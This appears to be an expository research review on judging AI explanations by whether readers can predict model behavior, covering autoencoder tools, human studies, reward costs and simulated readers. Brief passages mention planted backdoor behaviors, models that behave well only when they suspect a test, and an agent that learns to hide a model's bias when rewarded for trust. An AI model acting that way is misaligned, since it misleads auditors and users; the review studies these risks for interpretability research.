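In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the website Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. A reader with only the transcript noticed this and leaned toward the right answer, that changing the default would change which channel Gemma looked up. Another reader also saw the autoencoder's descriptions, which kept mentioning famous streamers. Because xqc is a famous streamer, this reader concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

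The descriptions usually covered both what the edit changed and the behavior, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's output for explicit statements that one caused the other. It found them for 3 of the 479 true claims it examined (0.6%), meaning claims whose edit did change the behavior. Searching every position in the transcript, rather than only those the reader had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what a reader could already work out from the transcript.

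In earlier work, the same kinds of tools helped agents find behaviors that researchers had planted in a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to find because they show up as concepts unrelated to the conversation. A hypothetical model with a secret word might keep activating the concept "moon" while discussing taxes, and an agent could then report that concept. By contrast, the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, where nothing stands out. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a tool's success on planted behaviors is weak evidence that it will help with ordinary ones.

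Researchers can use the tools to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means, but a correct suggestion may not tell a capable reader anything new. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. They described each behavior, without its cause, to two Claude models that predate the publication. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to settle how useful the tools are for suggesting hypotheses.

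The negative result has limits. Claude was already good at predicting from the transcript, and a person who starts from a lower level might gain more from the same tools or be misled more often. Some of the claims may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much room for improvement there was. All three tools read activations, and other methods might reveal causes better. CHIVE also selects behaviors that an edit to the prompt can explain, whereas auditors need such tools most when no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The tools' failure on CHIVE's easier cases is still a bad sign for these harder ones.

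CHIVE is appealing for training mainly because the right answers come from the target model's responses and don't depend on the agent's theory about what caused those responses. Karvonen and colleagues used the same kind of claims to train models to predict their own behavior.

### Agreement with published explanations

Rewarding an agent for agreeing with published expert descriptions would require no readers. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with experts by having GPT-5 judge which expert description matched each of the agent's descriptions. The agent's score was the share of components for which GPT-5 picked the right one.

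Some of the expert descriptions in the answer key were unreliable, and the six published analyses contain only 25 descriptions for 143 components. One task has only two descriptions to choose from, so a judge that matched them at random would be right half the time. An agent could score well with a few good guesses about what such components usually do, without learning much about any of them.

The score also doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler system in which the same language model received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in a single step. The two scored about equally well, although only the agent could test its ideas. For example, one component seemed to help complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The agent wrote new sentences to check whether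 the component handled actions other than giving, as a careful researcher would, but it got no credit for this.

The agent's memorization of published findings was also hard to detect. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 directly about the published analysis of the Mary-and-John task, it named the exact components and their roles. While working as an agent, though, it never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly used different wording from the paper, and gave imperfect answers.

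The researchers then mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to test whether the agent was using the evidence. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was noise, then fell sharply, so the agent was not answering from memory alone. Accuracy may have held steady before that because the agent relied on memory or because it recognized the real pattern through the noise.

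Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no expert. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of swapping pairs of attention heads (components that move information between words) and used it to score how well the agent had grouped the heads. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

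The swap test checks the agent's work against the model itself, which makes it harder to pass from memory than a comparison with published papers. But it scores only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly would receive the same score even if its description of every group were nonsense.

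## Why convincing explanations often do not help

Many of the explanations in these experiments convinced readers without improving their predictions. Accuracy alone doesn't show why. If readers correctly predict 60% of the refund model's decisions with or without an explanation, they may have learned nothing new from it, or learned something true and failed to apply it. In the first case the agent needs to find out more about the model, and in the second it needs to write better. Small changes to the test can often distinguish the two cases.

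### The reader already expected it

Explanation B, that the model weighs each request carefully, doesn't change what readers predict. A true explanation can have the same problem. "The model refuses refunds for shoes that customers wore out years ago" may be accurate, but most readers would have predicted that without the explanation.

Comparing against people who see no explanation shows whether the explanation tells readers anything they wouldn't have guessed, provided that the model does something surprising on some of the test items. Otherwise, even an excellent explanation can barely improve their predictions. An easier check is to ask people who have never seen the model to write down how they think it decides. If their guesses match the agent's explanation, reading it can't help them much.

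### It fits one case but not the next

The explanation "The model refused because the customer mentioned a lawyer" may be true of the kettle request and still mislead a reader about the next customer. She mentions that she is a lawyer, so the reader may expect another refusal, but she gets her refund.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* measured how often language models' written explanations mislead people in this way. In its introductory example, a model says eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also say penguins can fly. If it does, the explanation helped the reader predict the model's answer, even though it is wrong about birds.

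GPT-4 failed such a test. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, it answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. But it then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there.

To measure this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten related questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. Crowd workers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none. Let $C^*$ be the set of questions that remain, $h(x')$ the answer a reader infers for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of inferred answers that match:

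$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

An explanation could score well on precision while applying to almost nothing, so a second measure, generality, tracks how varied the questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity of two questions, such as the share of words they have in common. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it answers a wider range of questions.

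The table shows precision on the yes-or-no questions and on a second task, in which the model picked the better of two replies to a post. The readers were people on the first task and GPT-4 on the second.

| Model and when it wrote the explanation | Yes-or-no questions (%) | Better reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, before answering | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, after answering | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, before answering | 81.1 | 93.0 |
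| GPT-4, after answering | 83.9 | 91.5 |

People also explained their own answers to the yes-or-no questions and then answered related ones. Their explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples. More general explanations were neither more nor less precise.

The paper calls these scores low, since guessing would give about 50% on questions with two answers. A reader who relied on an explanation of a yes-or-no answer to predict the model would have been wrong roughly one time in five. But precision does not measure simulatability gain, because nobody predicted the answers without the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, a reader who knew the right answers and ignored the explanations would have predicted the models almost as well. An explanation that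 only repeats what readers expect can therefore have high precision.

These models date from 2023 or earlier. In their 2026 experiments, which did include a control, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from newer models help simulated readers predict those models.

### It lists what is there instead of what matters

An agent might report that the kettle request "describes a faulty product, a recent purchase and legal advice". All of this is true, but a reader still doesn't know which detail led to the refusal. The heat maps that marked a fox's ears had the same fault. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, an AI estimated the fat content of meals from pictures and listed the ingredients it had recognized. One participant said, "you can see what it's detecting but not why".

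To detect this fault, the experimenter changes one listed detail at a time and asks readers which change will alter the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models can change their answers when someone removes a comma, and can give different answers to the same prompt. The experimenter therefore has to run each version of the request several times and include some edits that shouldn't matter, to see how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

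### It is false

A reader who wants to predict a model needs an explanation that is true of the model. GPT-4's statement about pork in Morocco was correct, but it still led to the wrong prediction.

An explanation that is false about the model can make readers' predictions less accurate than if they had no explanation, especially on items where it contradicts what they would have guessed. To check that precision could detect bad explanations, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* made models argue for the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

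A false explanation can be hard to distinguish from a true one that the model applies narrowly. GPT-4 may have answered the BLT question for the reason it gave and then not applied that reason to pork belly, or the reason may have had nothing to do with either answer. Changing the city in the original question would help to settle this. If GPT-4 also said that BLTs are hard to get in Chicago, religion probably wasn't the reason for its answer about Casablanca.

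### It asks too much of the reader

A model's raw weights are a completely faithful account of how it works, as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* notes, but hardly anyone could use them to predict an output. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, even eight weights were too many for most people estimating apartment prices. An experimenter can test for overload by shortening the explanation without removing anything important, or by giving readers more time. If their predictions improve, overload was the problem and the explanation's content was fine.

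When people are free to ignore an explanation that takes effort to understand, they may do so without noticing. Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for a simulated nutrition AI. One showed four similar meals whose fat content the AI knew, and the other listed the ingredients. In the first experiment, 183 crowd workers predicted whether the AI would judge a meal to be above a certain fat content. In the second, 65 others saw the AI's answer with an explanation and made their own judgment.

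| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Own judgment, AI right: correct | 78% | 81% |
| Own judgment, AI wrong: correct | 63% | 48% |
| Own judgment: preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

The workers who predicted the AI said the ingredient lists took more thought. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making their own judgments avoided this effort and followed the AI, which would explain why they missed more of its errors. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure effort in the second experiment.

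The results are a problem for prediction tests too, because a reward based on prediction would have rated the two kinds of explanation equally. The prediction scores were also poor. Workers saw each meal's true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the correct answer would have beaten the average worker by about 11 points.

### It makes readers surer without informing them

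Some explanations change what people do even though they contain no information. In one psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

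Eiband, Buschek and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used the app to plan meals for their mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw fuller explanations of how the app calculated its recommendations.

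Eight of the ten people who saw placebo explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the group with fuller explanations and two in the group without any. Placebos may also have changed what people did. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions said that the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

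These differences are only suggestive because each group had ten people, and Eiband and colleagues report them without statistical tests. The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm, so even the fuller explanations described calculations that never happened. Placebos don't always make people more compliant. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and those who received bogus explanations followed the AI less often. Eiband and colleagues suggest adding a placebo group to future studies of explanations.

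People also overrate their understanding when nobody has tried to persuade them. Keil (2003) writes in *Folkscience* that people understand how the world works in far less detail than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure he and Leonid Rozenblit used to demonstrate this in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote out how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

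Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that explaining something unrelated also lowers people's ratings, so part of the drop may be general caution.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI model. The model used seven details, such as credit history and number of dependents, to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. A table of loan requests showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the predicted risk, as calculated by SHAP.

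In the larger of two studies, 107 crowd workers rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at five points. The average rating was 4.33 when they had seen only the model's predictions and 4.75 after they had explored the explanations. It changed little after they wrote down how the model worked (4.61) and took a prediction test (4.63), then fell to 3.64 when they saw their test results. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the 8 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

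Everyone took the test after seeing the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved predictions. It does show that readers were too confident, and that taking a test did little to correct this until they learned their scores. Comments from six people who thought aloud in the smaller study hint at the reason. They understood individual loan requests but struggled to judge how typical these were. One rule they inferred, that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, left out another detail that mattered.

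An experimenter can detect false confidence by asking readers how sure they are of each prediction, as Hong and Roth did, and checking whether confidence rises more than accuracy.

### Why approval cannot be the reward

People may not prefer useful explanations to useless ones, even on average. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* had people rate the plausibility of four explanations for the same question, then compared these ratings with each explanation's precision. The correlation was practically zero (0.012).

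Different raters' judgments correlated at 0.388, so disagreement among raters can't explain the result. Each precision score is also noisy because it is based on only about six questions, and this noise could hide a weak relationship. But Hase and Bansal's ratings didn't predict accuracy either. OpenAI's neuron descriptions are a partial exception, because people tended to prefer the ones with higher scores.

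Preferences also change with the task. The nutrition AI's users preferred to see similar meals as explanations when they had to predict its answers, and they preferred ingredient lists when they made their own judgments. But when 11 people made their own judgments while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. A reward based on preference would therefore depend on how the experiment was set up.

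Ratings are especially misleading for models that work in strange or unfair ways. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense in human terms. If a model relies on something odd, a true explanation of it will look odd too. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when a misleading explanation hid the bias than when a truthful one revealed it. An agent rewarded for trust would learn to hide the bias, even if nothing in its training resembled a deliberate attempt to cheat.

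Using expert raters may not solve this problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a layperson may find medical jargon convincing where a doctor would notice flawed reasoning. But even medical reasoning that a doctor would judge sound may have nothing to do with how a model reached its diagnosis. The developers who rated the Diplomacy hypotheses knew the game environment well, but they gave their best ratings to hypotheses that mostly failed to help.

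Readers' sense of understanding does not work as a reward because, as Chromik and colleagues' study shows, it stays high until people see how badly they predicted. Showing readers their test results before they rate their understanding would probably make the ratings more accurate, but the experimenter would already have the results and wouldn't need the ratings.

### What plausible explanations are good for

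Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model's explanations of its own answers can be valuable even though their faithfulness is doubtful. A doctor could weigh the clinical evidence a model presents for and against each possible diagnosis, then make the decision herself. Several models could supply competing arguments for a group to discuss. A language model could also put a technical but faithful explanation into plain words for people who couldn't otherwise use it. Sarkar (2024) similarly argues that such self-explanations can promote critical thinking but don't help people understand the model, so he proposes calling them "exoplanations" instead.

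This seems right when the question is about the patient. The doctor can check the evidence against the patient's records, and it doesn't matter how the model came up with it. But an auditor is asking about the model, and a good argument for refusing the kettle customer would not help her learn why the model refused. Even when people use such texts only as arguments, the texts can increase over-reliance, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school questions.

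Herrewijnen and colleagues advise treating explanations as arguments, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to square with that advice. Their opinion paper reports no experiments. To test whether explanations support decisions, they propose comparing people who get an explanation with people who get none or a simpler one, and measuring their accuracy, speed and harmful overrides of the AI. An agent that writes arguments for doctors would then be rewarded based on the doctors' decisions, not on how convincing they found the arguments.

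## Turning readers' answers into a reward, and what it costs

To train on readers' predictions, an experimenter has to turn the predictions for each explanation into a single number, and do this thousands of times. The formulas are simple, but collecting enough predictions is expensive.

### Three ways to compute the score

If $a_1$ is readers' accuracy with an explanation and $a_0$ their accuracy without it, the simulatability gain is $a_1 - a_0$. If readers are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 70% with it, the gain is 0.10. The largest possible gain depends on how well readers do unaided, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the room for improvement:

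$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

In the example, this normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so the explanation removed a quarter of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanation misled people. Mayne and colleagues warn that the score becomes noisy when the denominator is small. A chance difference of two percentage points changes the normalized gain by 0.40 if unaided readers are already right 95% of the time, but by only 0.05 if they are right 60% of the time.

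Neither formula takes account of how sure readers are. If they state probabilities, the experimenter can use the log score instead. Let $q_i$ be the probability a reader gave to the output that the target model actually produced on item $i$. Over $n$ items, the gain is:

$$G_{\log} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln q_i^{\text{with}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln q_i^{\text{without}}$$

Readers get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes a refusal is 70% likely has an expected score of −0.61 if she says 70% and −1.39 if she says 99%. The score also penalizes explanations that raise confidence without improving accuracy, as GPT-4's mostly did in Hong and Roth's study. In a hypothetical example, readers are right 60% of the time with or without the explanation, but they state 60% confidence without it and 90% with it. The accuracy gain is zero, while the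 average log score falls from −0.67 to −0.98. One drawback is that a reader who gives 0% to the actual output scores minus infinity, so the experimenter has to limit answers to a range such as 1% to 99%.

### How many answers a verdict takes

Readers' accuracy is partly luck. Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With separate groups of readers, each group has to supply about this many independent answers:

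$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[a_0(1-a_0) + a_1(1-a_1)]}{(a_1-a_0)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% threshold and the 80% chance. For a gain from 60% to 70%, $n$ is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 answers per group. For a gain from 60% to 65%, it is about 1,466. Gains of this size are realistic, since Mayne and colleagues measured gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points for 18 language models, using simulated readers. Hase and Bansal had 179 to 320 answers per comparison, which helps explain why their results were so uncertain.

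The formula assumes that every answer is independent, but people usually answer many items each. A careless reader gets a lot of them wrong, so her twentieth answer adds less information than the first answer from someone new. If each person gives $m$ answers and any two answers from the same person have correlation $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 answers from each reader and a correlation of only 0.05 (both invented), the number of answers needed rises by a factor of 1.95, from 353 to 688. Repeated items cause the same problem. If a hundred people answer the same four refund requests, the experimenter learns a lot about those four but little about any others. Hase and Bansal accepted some of this loss by giving everyone the same items, and they allowed for it in their confidence intervals by resampling both readers and items.

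*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise found that accounting for differences between raters raises p-values and the budget needed for a significant result. Its recommendation to collect more responses per item comes from ratings of harmful text, where people disagree about the right answer. In a prediction test, the target model's output determines the right answer, so spreading the same number of responses over more items is probably better.

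### The price of a training run

In a hypothetical training run, the agent writes 8 candidate explanations of the refund model at each of 500 updates. Each explanation gets 353 answers, so one update takes 2,824 answers, more than Hase and Bansal collected in their whole experiment. The full run needs 8 × 500 × 353 = 1,412,000 answers. At the $15 an hour that Hase and Bansal paid, and one answer per minute, each answer costs $0.25 and the run costs about $353,000. Detecting 5-point gains would cost nearly $1.5 million.

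Real runs can be much larger. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a small language model for 8,000 updates, each using 32 groups of 8 responses, for a total of about 2 million responses. If each response were a new explanation with 353 answers from readers, paying the readers would cost about $181 million.

The $353,000 doesn't include a no-explanation control, because ranking the candidates doesn't require one. Suppose all eight candidates explain the same behavior, and readers without an explanation would have accuracy $a_0$. Candidate $i$ has accuracy $a_i$ and earns the reward $(a_i - a_0)/(1 - a_0)$. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels the $a_0$ in the numerator, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the $1 - a_0$. The advantages are therefore the same whether unaided readers would have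 scored 40% or 65%. But if the candidates score between 52% and 58% and unaided readers would have scored 60%, every explanation lowers accuracy, and training still pushes the agent toward the least harmful one. Detecting this requires a control group, and running one every 25 updates would add less than $2,000 to the invented budget.

A control is also necessary for comparing explanations of different behaviors, because readers can guess some behaviors more easily than others.

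### Why training can use noisier answers

The figure of 353 is for reaching a reliable verdict on one explanation. Training doesn't need reliable verdicts, because errors in individual rewards can cancel out over many updates. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove this for REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method. If the noise in the rewards is independent and averages zero, the expected update stays the same. When the agent receives one reward per explanation, the noise adds at most this much variance to the update:

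$$\frac{\sigma^2 W^2}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of explanations scored, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each reward, and $W^2$ depends on the agent rather than the readers. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides $\sigma^2$ by $n$, so the limit depends only on $nK$, the total number of answers. Collecting 3 answers on each of 100 explanations therefore adds as much noise as collecting 300 answers on one, but it lets the agent learn from 100 attempts.

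In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of how noisy rewards affect learning with GRPO. In it, every output is good or bad, and an imperfect check rewards some of each. Let $J$ be the share of good outputs that earn the reward minus the share of bad outputs that do. If $J$ is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. If $J$ is negative, the model being trained learns to produce bad outputs. They tested this by training a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. As predicted, its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

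A single reader's answer can serve as such a check. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time with good explanations and 60% with bad ones, so $J$ is 0.10. If half of the agent's explanations are good, the formulas in *Rate or Fate?* imply that learning starts at about a tenth of the speed that a perfect check would allow. With $n$ answers per explanation, the speed is roughly proportional to:

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.225/n}}$$

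The 0.05 comes from real differences between good and bad explanations, and the $0.225/n$ comes from noise in readers' answers. The table uses these two terms to estimate how many updates would match the invented run's early progress. It includes $1 for producing each explanation, which is realistic: in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid $65 for MAIA's descriptions of 100 neurons in one image model and $116 for 100 in another.

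| Answers per explanation | Updates | Explanations | Readers' pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 500 | 4,000 | $353,000 | $357,000 |
| 20 | 1,050 | 8,400 | $42,000 | $50,400 |
| 5 | 1,950 | 15,600 | $19,500 | $35,100 |
| 1 | 4,260 | 34,080 | $8,520 | $42,600 |

Using five answers per explanation is the cheapest of these options, at about a tenth of the original cost, but it takes nearly four times as many updates. The estimates are optimistic for the noisier options, because many of their updates push the agent in a random direction. The agent may therefore have to learn in smaller steps, which would take even longer.

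This saving depends on the errors being random. Timor and colleagues also show that averaging cannot remove a systematic bias. For example, if long explanations make readers spend more time on each question and therefore answer better, the agent will learn to write long explanations, no matter how many answers the experimenter collects.

How errors fall within a group of candidates also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that the same error rate can preserve, reverse or erase the comparisons within a group. For example, if the marking program swapped "approve" and "refuse" for one group of candidates, all of that group's advantages would change sign. In the paper's experiments, a Qwen model trained with errors applied to whole groups still did about as well on science questions as one trained on clean rewards, although each setting had only one run.

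### Delay, fatigue and the supply of readers

At one answer per minute, the 2,824 answers for one update take 47 hours of work. A panel of 47 people could finish in an hour, but someone would have to assemble a panel 500 times. With 5 answers per explanation, an update takes only 40 minutes of work, but 1,950 updates would take more than five years at one a day. Testing explanations of many behaviors in parallel would shorten this. Off-policy training would also help, because it lets a model learn from outputs that an earlier version wrote, so training could continue while answers arrive.

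Someone who has read one explanation of the refund model can't fairly test another, because she remembers the first. If nobody could judge two explanations of the same model, the original run would need about 70,600 people at 20 answers each. People can come back if the experimenter rotates through many target models, but they will probably get better at the test, so rewards may rise even if the explanations don't improve. Testing all candidates for a behavior at the same time keeps the ranking fair, and an occasional control group would show whether unaided readers are improving too.

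Tired readers make more mistakes or quit. Some of Hase and Bansal's students had to stop early, so the researchers used only the items those students had answered both before and after seeing explanations. Randomizing the order of items would at least prevent fatigue from hurting one candidate more than another.

Experts are harder to replace than crowd workers. *EuroExec* (2026), which uses human experts to evaluate language models on business decisions, notes that a new panel would produce different numbers. It also predicts that as the organization loses access to the original experts, testing newer models will require repeating the whole study. A training run that lasts for months could also lose its experts.

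An auditor who charges $100 an hour costs almost seven times as much as a student at $15. The number of answers needed falls with the square of how much good explanations help the reader, so the auditor is worth the price only if they help her about 2.6 times as much as they help the student. This could happen with technical explanations that a student can't follow. Even if it doesn't, the experimenter may need some auditors to check that the agent isn't learning to write only for students.

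### Getting more from each human answer

Oikarinen and colleagues greatly reduced the cost of testing descriptions of neurons in image models. In their test, crowd workers see a description such as "lizard" and mark which of 15 images show one, for $0.06 in total. The score is the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations. Having three people mark every image in the dataset would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample would cost less, but it might contain no lizards.

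They therefore used importance sampling, which selects informative images more often but gives them less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. They were more likely to select an image if the neuron's activation was unusual and SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, classified the image as containing the concept. This required about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling.

Oikarinen and colleagues also saved money by changing how they combined ratings. Crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which makes their answers unreliable for rare concepts. If 1% of images show a lizard and two workers both see one in an image, they have only a 31% chance of being right. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image, then updated it using the workers' answers. This cut the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five. They tested 1,000 descriptions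 for $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 for ordinary methods of similar accuracy.

These workers earned a fraction of a cent per image for recognizing concepts in pictures. Predicting a model's behavior takes much longer, so it would require higher pay. The score also depends partly on SigLIP's output, so an agent trained on it might learn to produce whatever SigLIP rates highly.

Choosing informative items could still help a prediction test. Suppose two explanations of the refund model lead readers to the same predictions on 90% of requests. On the other 10%, readers are right 75% of the time with one explanation and 25% with the other. The overall difference in accuracy is 5 percentage points, and detecting it on random requests takes well over a thousand answers per explanation. If the experimenter uses only the requests where the predictions differ, 12 answers per explanation are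 enough, but a person or a language model must first find those requests.

Testing every candidate on the same items also reduces the number of answers needed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that comparing translation systems on different sentences instead of the same ones increased the variance of comparisons based only on human judgments by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. An experimenter could also stop collecting answers for candidates that are clearly losing. The sample then depends on earlier answers, which many statistical methods don't allow. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method that allows this.

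Gao and colleagues also combine a few human judgments with many automatic ones, a method known as prediction-powered inference. To compare two explanations, let $Y$ be the difference in whether people predict an item correctly, and $F$ the same difference for a simulated reader. The estimate is:

$$\hat{D} = \lambda\,\text{mean}_{\text{many}}(F) + \text{mean}_{\text{few}}(Y - \lambda F)$$

The first average covers many items that only the simulated reader answers. The second covers a few items that people also answer, and it corrects the simulated reader's average error. The number $\lambda$ sets the simulated reader's weight. In the translation experiments, 95% confidence intervals based on one automatic judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining that judge with human scores raised the rate to about 95%.

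A simpler use of automatic scores may give most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) divided items into ten bins by automatic score, collected human judgments from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged only the human judgments. Adding the best fixed correction of the kind Gao and colleagues use reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main comparisons. Training depends on the ranking, and Liu, Zou and colleagues also found that more accurate estimates for each system did not always make it easier to pick the best one.

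The savings from prediction-powered inference depend on how closely the simulated reader matches people. Gao and colleagues show that the share of human answers saved is about the square of the correlation between $Y$ and $F$, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time. If both choices were equally common, the correlation would be about 0.37, which would save 13%. GPT-4.1 agreed with Hong and Roth's readers only about 57% of the time, which would save about 2%. These estimates are rough because both studies measured agreement on single answers rather than on the difference between two explanations.

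## Replacing people with simulated readers

A simulated reader takes the same test as a person, but it doesn't get tired and costs far less. One set of experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* needed more than 400,000 predictions. Paying people $0.25 for each one would have cost over $100,000, whereas all of the paper's experiments together took 590 hours on H100 AI chips. These savings make simulated readers the obvious way to score thousands of explanations, but a high score is only worth rewarding if people would also have learned something from the explanation.

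### A trained classifier or a prompted language model

To train a classifier as a simulated reader, the experimenter collects many examples of what a person would see in the test, along with the target model's outputs. The classifier learns to predict the outputs, and its accuracy on new examples is the score. Hase and colleagues used T5-Base as the classifier.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) applied the idea to other tasks under the name SimEvals. The method trains a separate model for each question that an explanation should help people answer, such as what the target model will output, how an edit would change the output, or whether the training data contained a bug. Its purpose is to find which kinds of explanation are worth testing on people. In comparisons with human studies, SimEvals could identify which explanations would help.

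A high score from a trained classifier shows that the explanations contain usable information, but not that a person would find it. Suppose the refund model's refusals always came with slightly longer explanations than its approvals. A classifier trained on thousands of examples would learn this and predict every output, while a person who read a few explanations would never notice. A low score is somewhat more informative, since a person is unlikely to find a pattern that the classifier missed, unless finding it takes background knowledge that the classifier lacks.

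A prompted language model needs no further training. The experimenter puts the explanation and the test item into a prompt and asks for a prediction. This is closer to what a person does, because the language model can apply an unfamiliar kind of explanation and fill gaps with general knowledge.

*ALMANACS* (2023) turned this test into a benchmark for explanations of language models. Its questions cover twelve safety-related topics, such as ethical reasoning, and the test questions differ systematically from those explained to the simulated reader. Averaged over all topics, none of the four kinds of explanation tested did better than the no-explanation control.

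*ConSim* (2025) used a similar test to compare ways of extracting concepts from text classifiers. A simulated reader, such as GPT-4o-mini, saw 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 others. Half of the outputs were wrong, for the same reason as in Hase and Bansal's test. Some prompts also listed the concepts that mattered most for each class. Three extraction methods did better than the control and two did worse. This ranking was similar across datasets, target models and simulated readers.

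But simulated readers can agree with each other and still disagree with people. Hase and colleagues, and Hong and Roth, checked this directly by giving people and simulated readers the same items, and found moderate agreement at best. The three newer studies below used only simulated readers, so their results can't show how much the explanations would help people.

### Eighteen models explain themselves

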